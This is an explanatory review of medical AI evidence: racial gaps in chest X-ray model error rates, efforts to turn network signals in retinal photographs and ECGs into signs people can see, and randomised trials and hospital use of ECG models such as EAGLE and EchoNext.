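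Sutariya and Petersen give a reason to doubt that reducing a model's encoding of race always narrows the gap in diagnostic performance between racial groups. On Stanford data, cropping X-rays to the lungs reduced encoding, and the average gap in AUC fell from 0.078 to 0.068. Blacking out everything except the lungs reduced encoding further, but the gap was 0.079. On Boston data, cropping reduced neither the encoding nor the gap. They report no margins of error for the gaps, so differences this small may be noise.

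### One threshold for groups with different scores

Differences in error rates can arise even when a model ranks the patients in every group equally well. All it takes is for one group to receive lower scores than another while the hospital applies the same threshold to both. In this invented example, a model scores ten patients in each group for fluid around the lung:

| Group and threshold | Scores without fluid | Scores with fluid | False alarms | Cases found |
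|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, threshold 50 | 22, 28, 34, 52, 58 | 46, 56, 64, 72, 84 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| B, threshold 50 | 2, 8, 14, 32, 38 | 26, 36, 44, 52, 64 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| B, threshold 30 | 2, 8, 14, 32, 38 | 26, 36, 44, 52, 64 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Every score in group B is 20 points lower than its counterpart in group A. Within each group, the patient with fluid scores higher in 22 of the 25 possible pairs, so both AUCs are 0.88. At a shared threshold of 50, the model raises no false alarms in group B but misses three of the group's five cases. Lowering group B's threshold to 30 makes the two groups' error rates equal without retraining the model.

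*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* compared 117 chest X-ray models. In the MIMIC-CXR dataset, none had a statistically significant difference in AUC between racial groups, but 107 had a significant difference in false-positive rates. In the median model, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. At Stanford, 54 models had a significant difference in false-positive rates, and the median gap was 6 per 100.

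Fewer false alarms often came with more missed disease. Among Boston patients under 40, the models wrongly flagged a median of 13 in 100 X-rays from Hispanic patients and 28 in 100 from White patients. They detected 50% of findings in the Hispanic patients and 70% in the White patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues interpreted this inverse pattern as selective underdiagnosis, but using the same threshold for both groups can produce it on its own. The missed disease harms Hispanic patients under either explanation, but if the threshold is the cause, adjusting it may be easier than building a new model.

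Training on racially balanced data did not narrow the gap. Replacing the trained image network with one that had random weights, leaving only the final step trained, did not narrow it either. The gap can therefore arise without an image network that has learned to recognise race.

The finding about AUCs is less certain than the one about false alarms. In Boston, a difference in AUC typically had to exceed about 0.08 to be significant, and the median observed difference was 0.06. Chance alone would produce a difference of about 0.046, so some real differences in ranking may have gone undetected. When the researchers pooled patients from several hospitals, 40 models showed a significant difference in AUC. But racial groups were unevenly spread across the hospitals, so that result may reflect differences between hospitals, much as in the pneumonia study.

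The study also does not identify why some groups get lower scores. Disease may be rarer or milder in those groups, or the model may be using race as a shortcut. Equal AUCs cannot rule out the shortcut. A model that detected race and took 20 points off every member of group B would produce exactly the table above, because subtracting the same amount from everyone in a group leaves their order, and therefore the group's AUC, unchanged.

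The small effect Kim and colleagues measured does not rule out dependence on race either. Suppose a model with an AUC of about 0.86 gives a fifth of patients scores that are 0.3 standard deviations too low. If scores follow bell curves and the disease is equally common in all groups, correcting the error would change the overall AUC by only about 0.002. But at a threshold where everyone else has a sensitivity of 84% and a false-positive rate of 30%, the affected patients would have a sensitivity of about 76% and a false-positive rate of about 20%. Testing for dependence on race therefore requires measuring errors at the threshold as well as AUC.

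Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object that separate thresholds for each race would require the hospital to know each patient's race, that self-reported categories have unclear boundaries, and that small groups provide too little data to set a reliable threshold. Lotter's thresholds for each type of X-ray avoid the first two problems but can correct only the part of the gap that comes from how hospitals take the images.

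A positive result can also be less reliable in one group than in another even when error rates are equal. Suppose a hospital achieved the invented example's 80% sensitivity and 40% false-positive rate in both Black and White patients, and fluid around the lung was as common in each group as the MIMIC-CXR labels indicate. About 43% of flagged White patients would have fluid, but only 28% of flagged Black patients would. A doctor would need those figures to judge how likely a flagged patient was to have fluid.

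## Experiments that make a model's signal visible to people

If doctors could learn the sign behind a model's finding, they could check the finding in an individual patient by looking for that sign, which an audit of error rates doesn't allow. Doctors may miss a sign because nobody has told them what to look for, and teaching can fix that. But the sign may also be too faint to see, or consist of dozens of small differences that nobody can weigh at a glance. Researchers have tried to make two of these signals visible, one for a person's sex in a fundus photograph and one for the risk of sudden cardiac death in an ECG.

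### What a saliency map leaves out

Most attempts start with a saliency map, which colours the areas of an image that most influenced the network's output. One common method, Grad-CAM, finds these areas by working backwards from the output. The map shows where these areas are, but not which of their features mattered. For example, a coloured patch over the optic disc could mean that the disc's size, shape, brightness or edge mattered, or the blood vessels crossing it.

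In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to tell men from women using 2,967 photographs of eyes damaged by diabetes. They first matched the two groups for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of eye disease. The better network had an AUC of 0.75. Its maps highlighted the macula in women, and the optic disc and outer blood vessels in men.

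The researchers suggest that diabetes may more often cause swelling at the macula in women and abnormal new blood vessels in men. That would matter for treatment, but the maps are weak evidence for it. The researchers acknowledge that the maps do not show which features or lesions the network used. A map that highlights the macula would look much the same whether the network was responding to swelling or to the shape of a healthy macula.

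### Measuring the eye by hand

Another approach is to measure the eye directly, without a network. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, photographed the right eyes of 112 healthy young Japanese adults, most of them short-sighted. They measured the angles of the main blood vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour of eight patches around it, then combined the most useful measurements in a formula. The formula produced the AUC of 0.78 that Korot and colleagues cite. The Japanese paper's abstract reports this figure as an accuracy rate of 77.9%, but its results section identifies it as an AUC.

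Men's retinas were redder around the optic disc, and women's were greener and bluer. In women, the upper artery on the temple side ran closer to the macula and the disc was more oval. Yamashita and colleagues attribute the redness to the choroid, a layer of blood vessels behind the retina, which is thinner in men, so its large red vessels show through more. They suggest that women's arteries may run closer to the macula because women's eyes tend to be shaped more like a rugby ball. No single feature stood out, which may be why ophthalmologists had never noticed the difference.

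Dieck, Ibarra and a group of geneticists and eye researchers replied with *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020). They trained their own network on UK Biobank photographs, and it identified sex correctly 82.9% of the time. They then used it to test ideas about the sign, including the idea that women's retinas have a mosaic pattern because women have two X chromosomes and each cell switches one off. People with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and so no mosaic. If the network relied on the pattern, it should have classified their photographs as male, but it classified 33 of 36 as female.

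Dieck and colleagues next moved a grey square across 120 photographs and recorded how the network's score changed. Covering the area around the optic disc strongly affected the score in 80% of the photographs, and covering the centre of the macula affected it in about half. This still gave only locations, so the team looked for the feature itself by marking the disc and fovea by hand in 15,000 photographs, but their sizes, shapes and distance apart hardly separated men from women. The researchers noticed a difference in the angles between blood vessels only after looking through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly.

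Both groups arrived at vessel angles, one from known anatomy and the other from a network's results. Unlike the other group, Dieck and colleagues found no colour difference, probably because they had evened out the colours before training. Their network's predictions on the original and the evened-out photographs overlapped little, which suggests that colour carries some information of its own.

Yamashita's group has since applied its method to older people in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026). The study used 1,653 healthy eyes from a survey of residents aged 40 or over on the Japanese island of Kumejima. A formula combined 42 measurements into an index from 0 (most masculine) to 1 (most feminine). The average was 0.35 for men and 0.64 for women, with wide overlap. The paper reports an accuracy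 of 80.4%, but this is again an AUC. With averages and overlap like these, the index would classify only about 74% of people correctly.

Yamashita and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements may not capture all the differences between men's and women's eyes, since Google's network had reached 0.97. The method also needs clear photographs. The team left out 555 of 2,208 normal eyes because it could not measure them.

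An explicit index lets researchers test what else varies with it, but the first results are weak. Smokers had more masculine eyes overall because 69% of the men smoked and only 15% of the women did. The difference disappeared within each sex, much as the testosterone prediction did in Qatar. Women with high blood pressure or diabetes had slightly more feminine eyes than other women, but only 27 women had diabetes. When the researchers analysed all the factors together, only sex was significantly related to the index.

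### Fourteen hypotheses tested on new eyes

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues criticise the 2020 Japanese study by Yamashita and colleagues for testing about 40 measurements on one set of eyes without correcting for the number of tests. Chance alone would make about two of 39 measurements look significant. Yamashita and colleagues found 25 significant differences, so chance cannot explain the overall result, but it could explain some of the weaker differences. The critics also point out that a network may not use the features people choose to measure.

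One team's method uses a network's behaviour to generate hypotheses, which researchers then test on photographs of eyes the network has never processed. The team trained a network to predict sex from 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes. Then they made saliency maps, and used software to alter photographs so that the network scored them as more male or more female. The "male" versions gained thick, tube-like structures resembling blood vessels, and their optic discs became sharper. From these pictures the team wrote down 14 hypotheses, such as that men have a larger optic disc, or that they have more branches in their retinal vessels.

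They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs and reported that nine held up. They then retested nine on another 400 photographs, correcting for the number of tests, and five held up again. The differences below are in standard deviations, and the first five rows show the confirmed findings.

| Expected difference in men | First 100 photographs | Next 400 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| More points where vessels branch | 0.98 | 0.30 |
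| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| Darker ring around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Greater total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| More vessels in the upper quadrant on the temple side | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Larger optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| More vessels across the whole photograph | 0.59 | 0.01 |

Every difference shrank in the larger set, and some vanished. This is common when researchers pick the most striking results from a small study, because chance has usually exaggerated them. Without the last 400 photographs, the team would have reported that men have noticeably larger optic discs.

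The five findings are less secure than "verified" suggests. The p-values match one-sided tests, which check for a difference only in the predicted direction. That is defensible when the prediction is made in advance, but with ordinary two-sided tests the last two findings would not have been statistically significant. The vessel measurements also overlap, since a retina with more branching points will have more branches, so the five findings may amount to two: men have more visible blood vessels and a darker ring around the disc. The ring is more convincing because it agrees with the Japanese measurements, in which men's eyes had less green and blue light around the disc.

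The results also illustrate the problem with saliency maps. The maps highlighted the optic disc, so the team guessed that its size, brightness or edge differed between the sexes. Their tests didn't support any of these guesses, but did confirm a difference in the tissue just outside the disc.

The experiment showed that men's and women's eyes differ in the five features, but not that the network used those features. Critics had found the same gap in the Japanese study. To find out whether the network used them, researchers would have to change one feature at a time in a photograph, for example by darkening the ring, and see whether the network's answer changed.

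### Teaching people to tell the difference

Delavari and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the signs. The participants were 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of eye photographs. They were shown 100 pairs of images, each with one man's eye and one woman's, and asked to pick the man's. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time and the others 52.0%, and neither result was distinguishable from guessing.

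Everyone then trained for about 15 minutes, watching a short presentation on the new signs and practising on 50 pairs, with the correct answer shown after each. In a second test of 100 pairs without feedback, the ophthalmologists scored 65.9% and the others 66.2%, so the training had made sex partly perceptible to them in fundus photographs.

The AUC is the probability of correctly picking the man from a pair, so a score of 66% corresponds to an AUC of 0.66. The network that inspired the training scored 0.66 on one set of test photographs and 0.73 on another. Delavari and colleagues take this as consistent with people having learned everything they could from the network. But people and the network could get the same score by being right about different photographs. Checking whether they were right about the same ones would be a better test.

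Participants may have learned more than the lesson covered. If the five confirmed differences were independent, someone who judged them all perfectly would pick the man about 65% of the time. The differences overlap, so the true limit should be lower, yet participants reached 66%. They may have picked up other cues while practising, or the test pairs may have been easier than the 400 photographs. A group that practised with feedback but skipped the presentation would have helped to separate these explanations, but everyone received both the practice and the presentation.

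Years of experience with retinas made no difference. Delavari and colleagues compare this result with research on sorting day-old chicks by sex, which normally takes long practice to learn. Once researchers had identified a simple feature and explained it to novices, the novices did about as well as professionals. In such tasks, finding the sign may be harder than learning to use it.

In an earlier, less successful attempt, Dieck and colleagues put a quiz online that explained the signs, mainly the angle between vessels, and gave people 50 photographs for practice and 50 for the test. The 210 people who finished it averaged 54%. They judged one photograph at a time, which is harder than choosing from a pair, but their score is still equivalent to only about 56% on the Canadian task. Ophthalmologists again did no better than others.

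The best quiz scores, around 70%, do not show that some people have a talent for the task. If all 210 people had the same 54% chance of getting each photograph right, we would still expect the top score on a 50-question test to be about 73%.

Ipek Oruc, who led the Canadian work, says in the Djavad Mowafaghian Centre for Brain Health's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* that the gap between 66% and 100% means there are more differences to find. A better network might help find them. The Canadian team's training set was about 540 times smaller than Google's, and Dieck and colleagues complain that Google did not share its network, so nobody outside the company could search the strongest model for signs.

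### Morphing a low-risk ECG into a high-risk one

For the ECG, researchers used a second network to draw the sign that the first network used to predict sudden cardiac death. Obermeyer and colleagues built the first network using a dataset of more than 440,000 Swedish ECGs. According to the peer-review file for *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered via deep learning*, they set aside 40% of the data before they began. They planned to develop the network on the rest, freeze it, and only then open the data they had set aside.

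The published results come from that portion, which contained 119,541 ECGs from 35,885 patients under 80, according to Patient Care Online's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk* (2026). The AUC was 0.872. The network flagged 2.2% of the sample as high risk, and these patients had a 7.0% annual rate of sudden cardiac death. Patients with a low EF, the usual reason for implanting a defibrillator, made up 1.9% of the sample and had a rate of 4.6%. Flagged patients whose EF was known to be normal still had a rate of 6.4%.

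To show what a high-risk ECG looks like, the second network took a real trace from a low-risk patient and altered it in small steps, guided by the first network's risk score, until the trace scored as high risk. Unlike a saliency map, this gives a cardiologist an original and an altered trace to compare and describe.

Scientific American reports that many of the changes were already familiar, such as axis deviation, a tilt in the main direction the electrical signal takes across the ventricles. Another change had never appeared in the medical literature. In lead aVL, which records the heart's activity as if from the left shoulder, the tall upward spike of each beat (the R wave) ended in a slur instead of a clean drop.

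The researchers suspect the slur appears when scar tissue breaks up the signal as it travels through the muscle. Heart MRI scans of some high-risk patients showed fine, widespread scarring, which fits the idea, but nobody has yet confirmed it with tissue samples.

A morphed trace shows what raises the network's score, which may not be what raises a patient's risk. The team therefore turned the slur into two simple measurements and calculated them on real ECGs. The review file gives the results for the draft that the reviewers read, in which the network's high-risk group was smaller than in the published paper. Each measurement, taken in lead aVL, predicted sudden death with an AUC of only 0.58, compared with 0.84 for the full network. Among patients whose ECGs scored in the top 1.8% on one measurement, 1.6% died suddenly within a year, about three times the sample average. The rate in the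 group that the full network picked was 6.1%, almost twelve times the average.

One reviewer pointed out that the slur tends to occur together with two signs cardiologists already know, axis deviation and a block in one branch of the heart's wiring. If the slur only reflected the same problem, it would add nothing. The team replied with an analysis that included both known signs. In aVL, one of the two slur measurements added about as much useful information as axis deviation did, while any information the other added could have been due to chance. This supports the slur as a new sign, though a modest one. The analysis adjusted for other ECG measurements, but the review file does not list age among the adjustments, so ageing hearts could account for part of the effect.

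Another reviewer asked how much of the network's performance came from aVL. To find out, the team trained 12 more networks, each on a single lead, and also measured the slur in every lead. These are some of the results, using the second of the two measurements:

| Lead | AUC of the slur measurement | AUC of a network trained on that lead |
|---|---|---|
| aVL | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| III | 0.63 | 0.78 |
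| V5 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| V3 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| All twelve | | 0.84 |

The slur was easiest for people to see in aVL, but aVL was not the most informative lead. Measuring the slur in V3 was barely better than guessing, yet a network trained on V3 alone did almost as well as one trained on all twelve leads, so it must have used something other than the slur. All twelve leads record the same heartbeat, so they share much of the same information, including the heart rate and rhythm. Combining them still helped to find the patients at greatest risk. In the single-lead networks' high-risk groups, between about 2% and 5% of patients died suddenly within a year.

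The tests in other countries support the network more than they support the visible sign, and they did not all use the same outcome. In the US data, the outcome was a recorded episode of a dangerous heart rhythm, not death, and the published AUC was 0.822. In Taiwan, the researchers compared selected emergency patients who later had a cardiac arrest with others who did not, and the AUC was 0.767. A reviewer called these comparisons "forced" and suggested moving them to a supplement or dropping them. Obermeyer and colleagues kept them, arguing that no single definition of sudden cardiac death is perfect and that a network is more believable if it predicts several versions of it.

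That argument is reasonable for ranking patients, but a risk threshold may not transfer between countries. When the team applied the draft's Swedish threshold to the US hospital data, it flagged 22.6% of ECGs, compared with 1.8% in Sweden, partly because the American patients were sicker.

None of this shows that doctors should treat people because of the slur. Flagged patients who already had defibrillators were 54.4% less likely to die than expected, Patient Care Online reports. But their doctors had chosen them for the implant, so only a randomised trial could show that the device reduced deaths.

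### How much of each signal people can use

The *d*² scale used earlier for race gives a rough idea of how much of each signal researchers have translated.

| Signal | AUC of the human-readable version | AUC of the network | Share of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, by eye after brief training | 0.66 | 0.97 | 5% |
| Sex, from 42 measurements | 0.80 | 0.97 | 21% |
| Sudden cardiac death, from the slur in aVL | 0.58 | 0.84 | 4% |

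The figures for sex come from different groups of people. Google's network might have scored lower on the Canadian or Japanese photographs, which would make the translated share larger. The figure for sudden death includes only the newly discovered sign. Cardiologists can already see some of the remaining 96%, because axis deviation and other familiar warnings also contribute to the network's score.

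People may be able to find some of the remaining signal by looking harder. They noticed the signs around the optic disc only after a network prompted them to search there, and a stronger network might lead them to others. But the Japanese studies suggest that teaching has limits. Their formula needed dozens of measurements, none of them decisive, and a doctor who knew every one could not combine them by eye. Software could combine the measurements and list them for a doctor to check one by one, but the doctor still would not be able to see the overall finding.

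If a doctor finds the slur in aVL on a flagged ECG, it may be one reason for the warning. Its absence is a poor reason to dismiss the warning, because most of the information the network uses is elsewhere in the trace.

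## Trials and hospital use of ECG models

A randomised trial can show whether acting on an ECG model's warnings helps patients, even if doctors cannot find the sign behind them. Researchers randomly assign patients, or their doctors, to two groups. The model analyses every patient's ECG, but only the doctors in one group receive its warnings. Random assignment tends to make the groups alike in age, illness and other factors, including those nobody has measured. If doctors then find more disease in the group with warnings, or fewer of its patients die, the warnings are the likely reason.

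A trial of an ECG model also tests how doctors respond to its warnings. A warning helps a patient only if someone reads it, orders a scan and treats what the scan finds, so even an accurate model can fail in a trial.

### EAGLE: email alerts in primary care

*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (Yao et al., 2021) describes EAGLE, one of the first large trials, which Mayo Clinic ran in Minnesota and Wisconsin. The researchers randomly assigned 120 primary care teams at 45 clinics and hospitals either to receive the results of Mayo's low-EF model or to give usual care. Assigning whole teams reduces the risk that a clinician who gets alerts about some patients will look harder for weak hearts in the others.

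Over eight months, 22,641 adults with no known heart failure had an ECG during routine care, and the model flagged about 6% of them. If a flagged patient was in the alert group, the clinician received an email suggesting an ultrasound scan. The researchers counted new diagnoses of low ejection fraction (50% or less) within 90 days.

| | Usual care | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 11,068 | 11,573 |
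| Had an ultrasound scan | 18.2% | 19.2% |
| New diagnosis of low EF | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Flagged patients | 664 | 692 |
| Had an ultrasound scan | 38.1% | 49.6% |
| New diagnosis of low EF | 14.5% | 19.5% |

The counts of flagged patients come from a later analysis, *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*.

Among flagged patients, the alerts led to 11.5 more scans and 5 more diagnoses per 100 people. Roughly four in ten of the extra scans therefore found a low EF, about the same rate as among flagged patients in the usual-care group whom clinicians scanned without an alert. If clinicians had already been choosing the right patients, the extra scans should have found a low EF much less often. This is fairly good evidence that the model detects weak hearts that clinicians would otherwise miss.

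The gain across all patients was small. Mayo Clinic puts the gain at five new diagnoses per 1,000 people screened, but the alerts probably account for only about three of them. The model flagged 6% of patients, or 60 per 1,000, and the alerts led to 5 extra diagnoses per 100 flagged patients. The other extra diagnoses were in patients whom the model had cleared. They may be due to chance, or to clinicians in the alert group ordering slightly more scans for all patients, flagged or not. Many of the patients diagnosed also had only mildly weak hearts. In the alert group, 0.9% of patients had a newly found EF of 40% or less, compared with 0.6% under usual care.

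### Why half the flagged patients had no scan

Clinicians in the alert group did not order the suggested scan for about 350 of their 692 flagged patients. To find out why, Barry, Zhu and colleagues interviewed 29 clinicians from the five teams that had followed the alerts most often and the five that had followed them least (*Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, 2022).

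The reasons for not acting on alerts were mostly practical and had little to do with the signal being invisible. Some flagged patients already had known heart disease, and one clinician started to disregard the alerts after a few of these. Other patients had more urgent problems, such as cancer. The alerts came by email, outside the medical record and usually when the patient was not there, so acting on one could mean an extra half-hour phone call. Some concerned ECGs that another department had ordered, and the clinicians were unsure whose job it was to respond. They also worried about the cost of scans that turned out normal.

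The invisible signal made the results harder to explain to patients. One clinician was uneasy about phoning someone to suggest heart failure "because a computer said so". Another expected patients to ask why their doctor had not already noticed the problem. But teams that followed the alerts and teams that did not raised much the same points, so the interviews do not explain the difference between them.

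Clinicians' responses varied widely. AuntMinnie's *AI recommendations lead to more diagnoses of low LVEF* reports that 41 "high adopters" diagnosed low EF in 33.9% of their flagged patients, compared with 16.9% for the other 124 clinicians. According to Mayo Clinic, the high adopters tended to have less experience with complex patients. The researchers defined adoption by how often a clinician ordered the scan, and clinicians who order more scans will usually find more disease. Both groups scanned cleared patients at similar rates, which is more informative because it shows that the high adopters were responding to the alerts rather than ordering more scans for everyone.

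### Hospital patients in Taiwan

Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, tested a different low-EF model on 13,631 patients in a Taipei hospital who were not under a cardiologist's care. The researchers assigned each patient to a group by medical record number, and doctors saw an on-screen alert for flagged patients in one group. Within 30 days, doctors newly found an EF of 50% or less in 1.5% of patients in the alert group and 1.1% of the others. Among flagged patients, the rates were 13.0% and 8.9%.

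The alert group had more diagnoses despite having fewer scans. Doctors scanned 231 of its 629 flagged patients (37%), compared with 248 of 583 (43%) under usual care. But 34.2% of the alert group's scans found a low EF, compared with 20.2% under usual care. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the alerts made doctors more selective, partly by leading them to consult a cardiologist. Doctors did so for 29.3% of flagged patients in the alert group and 23.5% under usual care. The figures below, for flagged patients who had a scan, show how much of the difference this explanation can account for.

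| | Low EF found, usual care | Low EF found, alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor consulted a cardiologist | 17 of 68 (25%) | 36 of 96 (38%) |
| Doctor did not | 33 of 180 (18%) | 43 of 135 (32%) |

The scans found more disease in the alert group even when no cardiologist was involved, so consultations cannot fully explain the difference. The alert marked all flagged patients as high risk, so it did not indicate which of them to scan. It may have prompted doctors to examine these patients more carefully before deciding whom to scan. The alert group may also have included more patients with undiagnosed weak hearts by chance.

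The researchers also changed the trial's main outcome. They had registered a trial of 84,000 patients at several hospitals that would count EFs of 35% or less found within 90 days. They updated the registration in October 2024, more than a year after the study's last ECGs. They disclose the change and say the higher cutoff matters more for hospital patients, but the change probably affected the result. For an EF of 30% or less, doctors found 15 cases among flagged patients with alerts and 17 among those without, so the alerts helped only with less severe disease.

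*Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis, combined these two trials with one in Nigeria and found 36% more new diagnoses with the models than without (95% confidence interval 12% to 64%), or one extra diagnosis for every 204 people screened. The Nigerian trial is a doubtful addition because its participants were 1,195 pregnant or recently pregnant women, and everyone in the AI-screened group also had an ultrasound scan at the start, which could raise the number of diagnoses regardless of the model. The paper's text describes the evidence for extra diagnoses as highly certain, but its summary table rates the certainty as low, which seems fairer.

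### A trial that counted deaths

Detecting a weak heart helps a patient only if it leads to effective treatment. According to the review *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, neither EAGLE nor the 2025 Taiwanese trial was designed to show that patients benefited. Tsai and colleagues found nearly identical death rates over 30 days (4.3% with alerts and 4.5% without), but that is a short time for heart failure treatment to make a difference. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* concludes that trials have shown earlier detection but no improvement in deaths, hospital stays for heart failure or the number of patients starting recommended drugs. It advises against widespread use until larger and longer trials report.

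An earlier Taiwanese trial, which used a model that predicts death instead of low EF, did find fewer deaths. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), Lin and colleagues randomised 15,965 hospital patients treated by 39 physicians. The physicians received a warning when the ECG of a patient in the alert group indicated a high risk of death. The cardiologist Eric Topol wrote in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that none of the 88 randomised trials of medical AI published until then had survival as its main outcome.

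*Heart-Risk Model Saves Lives* reports that 3.6% of patients in the alert group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the others. Among the roughly 9% of patients whom the model flagged, the figures were 16% and 23%. This gap accounts for nearly all of the overall difference, as expected if the warnings prevented deaths. No single test can confirm a high risk of death, so the physicians acted on warnings they could not verify.

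It is less clear how the warnings helped. HCPLive (2024) reports that flagged patients in the alert group received more intensive care. Among flagged patients, 0.2% died of heart disease in the alert group, compared with 2.4% in the other group. The difference is large but rests on few deaths, one or two compared with about 16 if the groups were about equal in size. It also explains only about a third of the drop in deaths among flagged patients. The rest may have come from physicians watching these patients more closely. If so, a good warning based on blood pressure and other routine measurements might have helped too, but the trial did not compare the model with such a warning. Some of the same researchers ran both Taiwanese trials, so a repeat by another group in another country would make the survival result more convincing.

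### EchoNext in 85,000 patients

The developers of EchoNext, the model for several structural heart diseases, first tested it without telling doctors. NewYork-Presbyterian's *Can AI Detect Hidden Heart Disease?* (2025) reports that researchers ran it on the ECGs of nearly 85,000 patients who had never had an ultrasound scan of the heart. It flagged more than 7,500 (9%). Over the next year, 55% of the flagged patients had a first scan that their doctors ordered for other reasons. Nearly three-quarters of those scans showed structural heart disease, twice the rate for first scans in general.

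This was not a randomised trial, and since no doctor received a warning, it could not show whether warnings help. It did test the model on people whom nobody had yet sent for a scan, which the accuracy studies could not do. But the three-quarters figure applies only to flagged patients whose doctors decided to scan them. The PPV for all flagged patients depends on the other 45%, about 3,400 people, whose hearts nobody examined. Taking 7,500 flagged patients and a rate of 74% for "nearly three-quarters", the possibilities are:

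| If the flagged patients without a scan had disease | Flagged patients with disease | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3,050 | 41% |
| As often as first scans in general find it (37%) | 4,300 | 57% |
| As often as the flagged patients who had a scan (74%) | 5,550 | 74% |
| Always | 6,430 | 86% |

The first and last rows give the limits of the possible PPV. The third row is probably too optimistic, because doctors tend to scan the patients who seem most ill. NewYork-Presbyterian assumes the third row's rate when it estimates that scanning everyone might have found about 2,000 more cases, although the rounded figures here would give about 2,500. Even the lowest possible PPV, 41%, would be high for a screening test, partly because EchoNext looks for several diseases at once. The same calculation for the alert group in EAGLE gives limits of about 20% and 70%.

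The number of missed cases is much harder to estimate. EchoNext cleared about 77,500 people, and the state of most of their hearts is unknown. The model missed 1,550 cases if 2% of them had structural heart disease, and 7,750 if 10% did. With the figures for flagged patients taken from the second row of the table, its sensitivity would be 74% at the lower rate and 36% at the higher one. Cleared patients whose doctors ordered a scan anyway can't be used to determine the true rate, because they were probably sicker than the rest.

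EAGLE's published percentages imply that the model had given a negative result to more than four in ten of the patients newly diagnosed with low EF in the alert group. Clinicians found these cases because they ordered scans for reasons unrelated to the model. If they had trusted negative results enough to stop ordering those scans, using the model could have prevented more diagnoses than it added.

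Researchers could estimate how many cases the model missed by scanning a random sample of cleared patients. Suppose they scanned 1,000 of the 77,500 and found disease in 50. They would then estimate about 3,900 missed cases in total, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2,800 to 4,900. Scanning the sample would cost far less than scanning everyone, though the 950 people without disease would not benefit from their scans.

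### SAGE and the heart transplant

Doctors in the SAGE trial receive EchoNext's warnings. NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance to Aid Early Detection* explains that SAGE tests whether screening ECGs with the model improves the detection and management of structural heart disease. The trial covers eight emergency departments and was due to end in 2026, according to Physics World. University of Montreal's *Harnessing ECG Artificial Intelligence for Rapid Treatment and Accurate Identification* describes a separate randomised trial at one hospital, in which medical students, doctors and other staff use EchoNext.

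In June 2026, the developers published the case of one SAGE participant in *Nature Medicine*. The participant, a 45-year-old man, had come to an emergency department in Queens, New York, in February 2025 after four days of worsening breathlessness and a cough. His heart was beating fast and a blood test showed a slightly raised marker of heart injury, but his chest X-ray looked normal. He had recently breathed wildfire smoke, and the doctors sent him home with asthma treatment.

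EchoNext flagged his ECG, and the team called him back a week later for an ultrasound scan. The Star's *Doctors thought it was asthma. AI flagged a serious heart problem* (2026) reports that his EF was about 10% and his mitral valve was leaking. Genetic tests found a rare variant that can weaken the heart muscle and cause sudden death. Drugs did not stop his decline, and he received a heart transplant six months after the diagnosis.

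His ECG also looked abnormal to people, so this was not a clear example of an imperceptible signal. Roxana Mehran, president of the American College of Cardiology, told the newspaper that a cardiologist in a quiet office would have asked for a scan, but that this is easy to overlook in a busy emergency room. The physician Vinay Prasad is harsher in *AI will beat your doctor*, arguing that a breathless 45-year-old smoker with an abnormal ECG and a raised heart marker needed a full heart examination whatever the software reported. He also criticises the case report for omitting the marker's exact value.

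Pierre Elias, who led EchoNext's development, replies in the same article that many ECGs are abnormal and that scanning every such patient would "probably bankrupt healthcare". He adds that nobody would have expected such severe heart failure in an otherwise healthy man of that age. Both sides may be right. The doctors had enough information to order a scan, and the model still picked this man out from many others with abnormal ECGs. That would make the model useful as a safety net for busy doctors, but it would not show that the model detects signals they cannot see.

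This case shows that the whole process can work, since the model flagged an ECG that doctors had not followed up, staff acted on the warning, and the scan found a serious disease. But NewYork-Presbyterian runs EchoNext on nearly 500,000 ECGs a year, and one success is not enough to estimate how often the model helps, raises a false alarm or misses a case. Nor can anyone know what would have happened to this man without the warning. With an EF of 10%, he would probably have returned to hospital soon, but he might not have arrived in time for the same treatment. Researchers can estimate what difference the warnings make for a group of patients by running a trial that also follows similar patients whose doctors receive no warning.

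### Commercial interests and cost

Many of the people and institutions behind this evidence may profit from the models. Mayo Clinic holds a patent on its low-EF model and has licensed it to Anumana and to Eko, which makes hand-held heart devices. Mayo will not earn money from the model's use on its own patients. Three of the model's inventors, including Attia and Friedman, may also benefit financially. Mayo paid for most of EAGLE, with help from a family foundation.

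Columbia has applied for a patent on EchoNext. Medical Economics notes that Elias is the founder and chief executive of Pathway Labs, which markets it. Pathway Labs recently raised $8.5 million, partly from NewYork-Presbyterian, so the hospital has invested in a product whose results it publicises. Public bodies and charities, including the NIH, funded the research behind the *Nature* paper. These financial ties do not make the findings wrong, but the claim that this was the first transplant attributable to AI comes from the company that sells the software.

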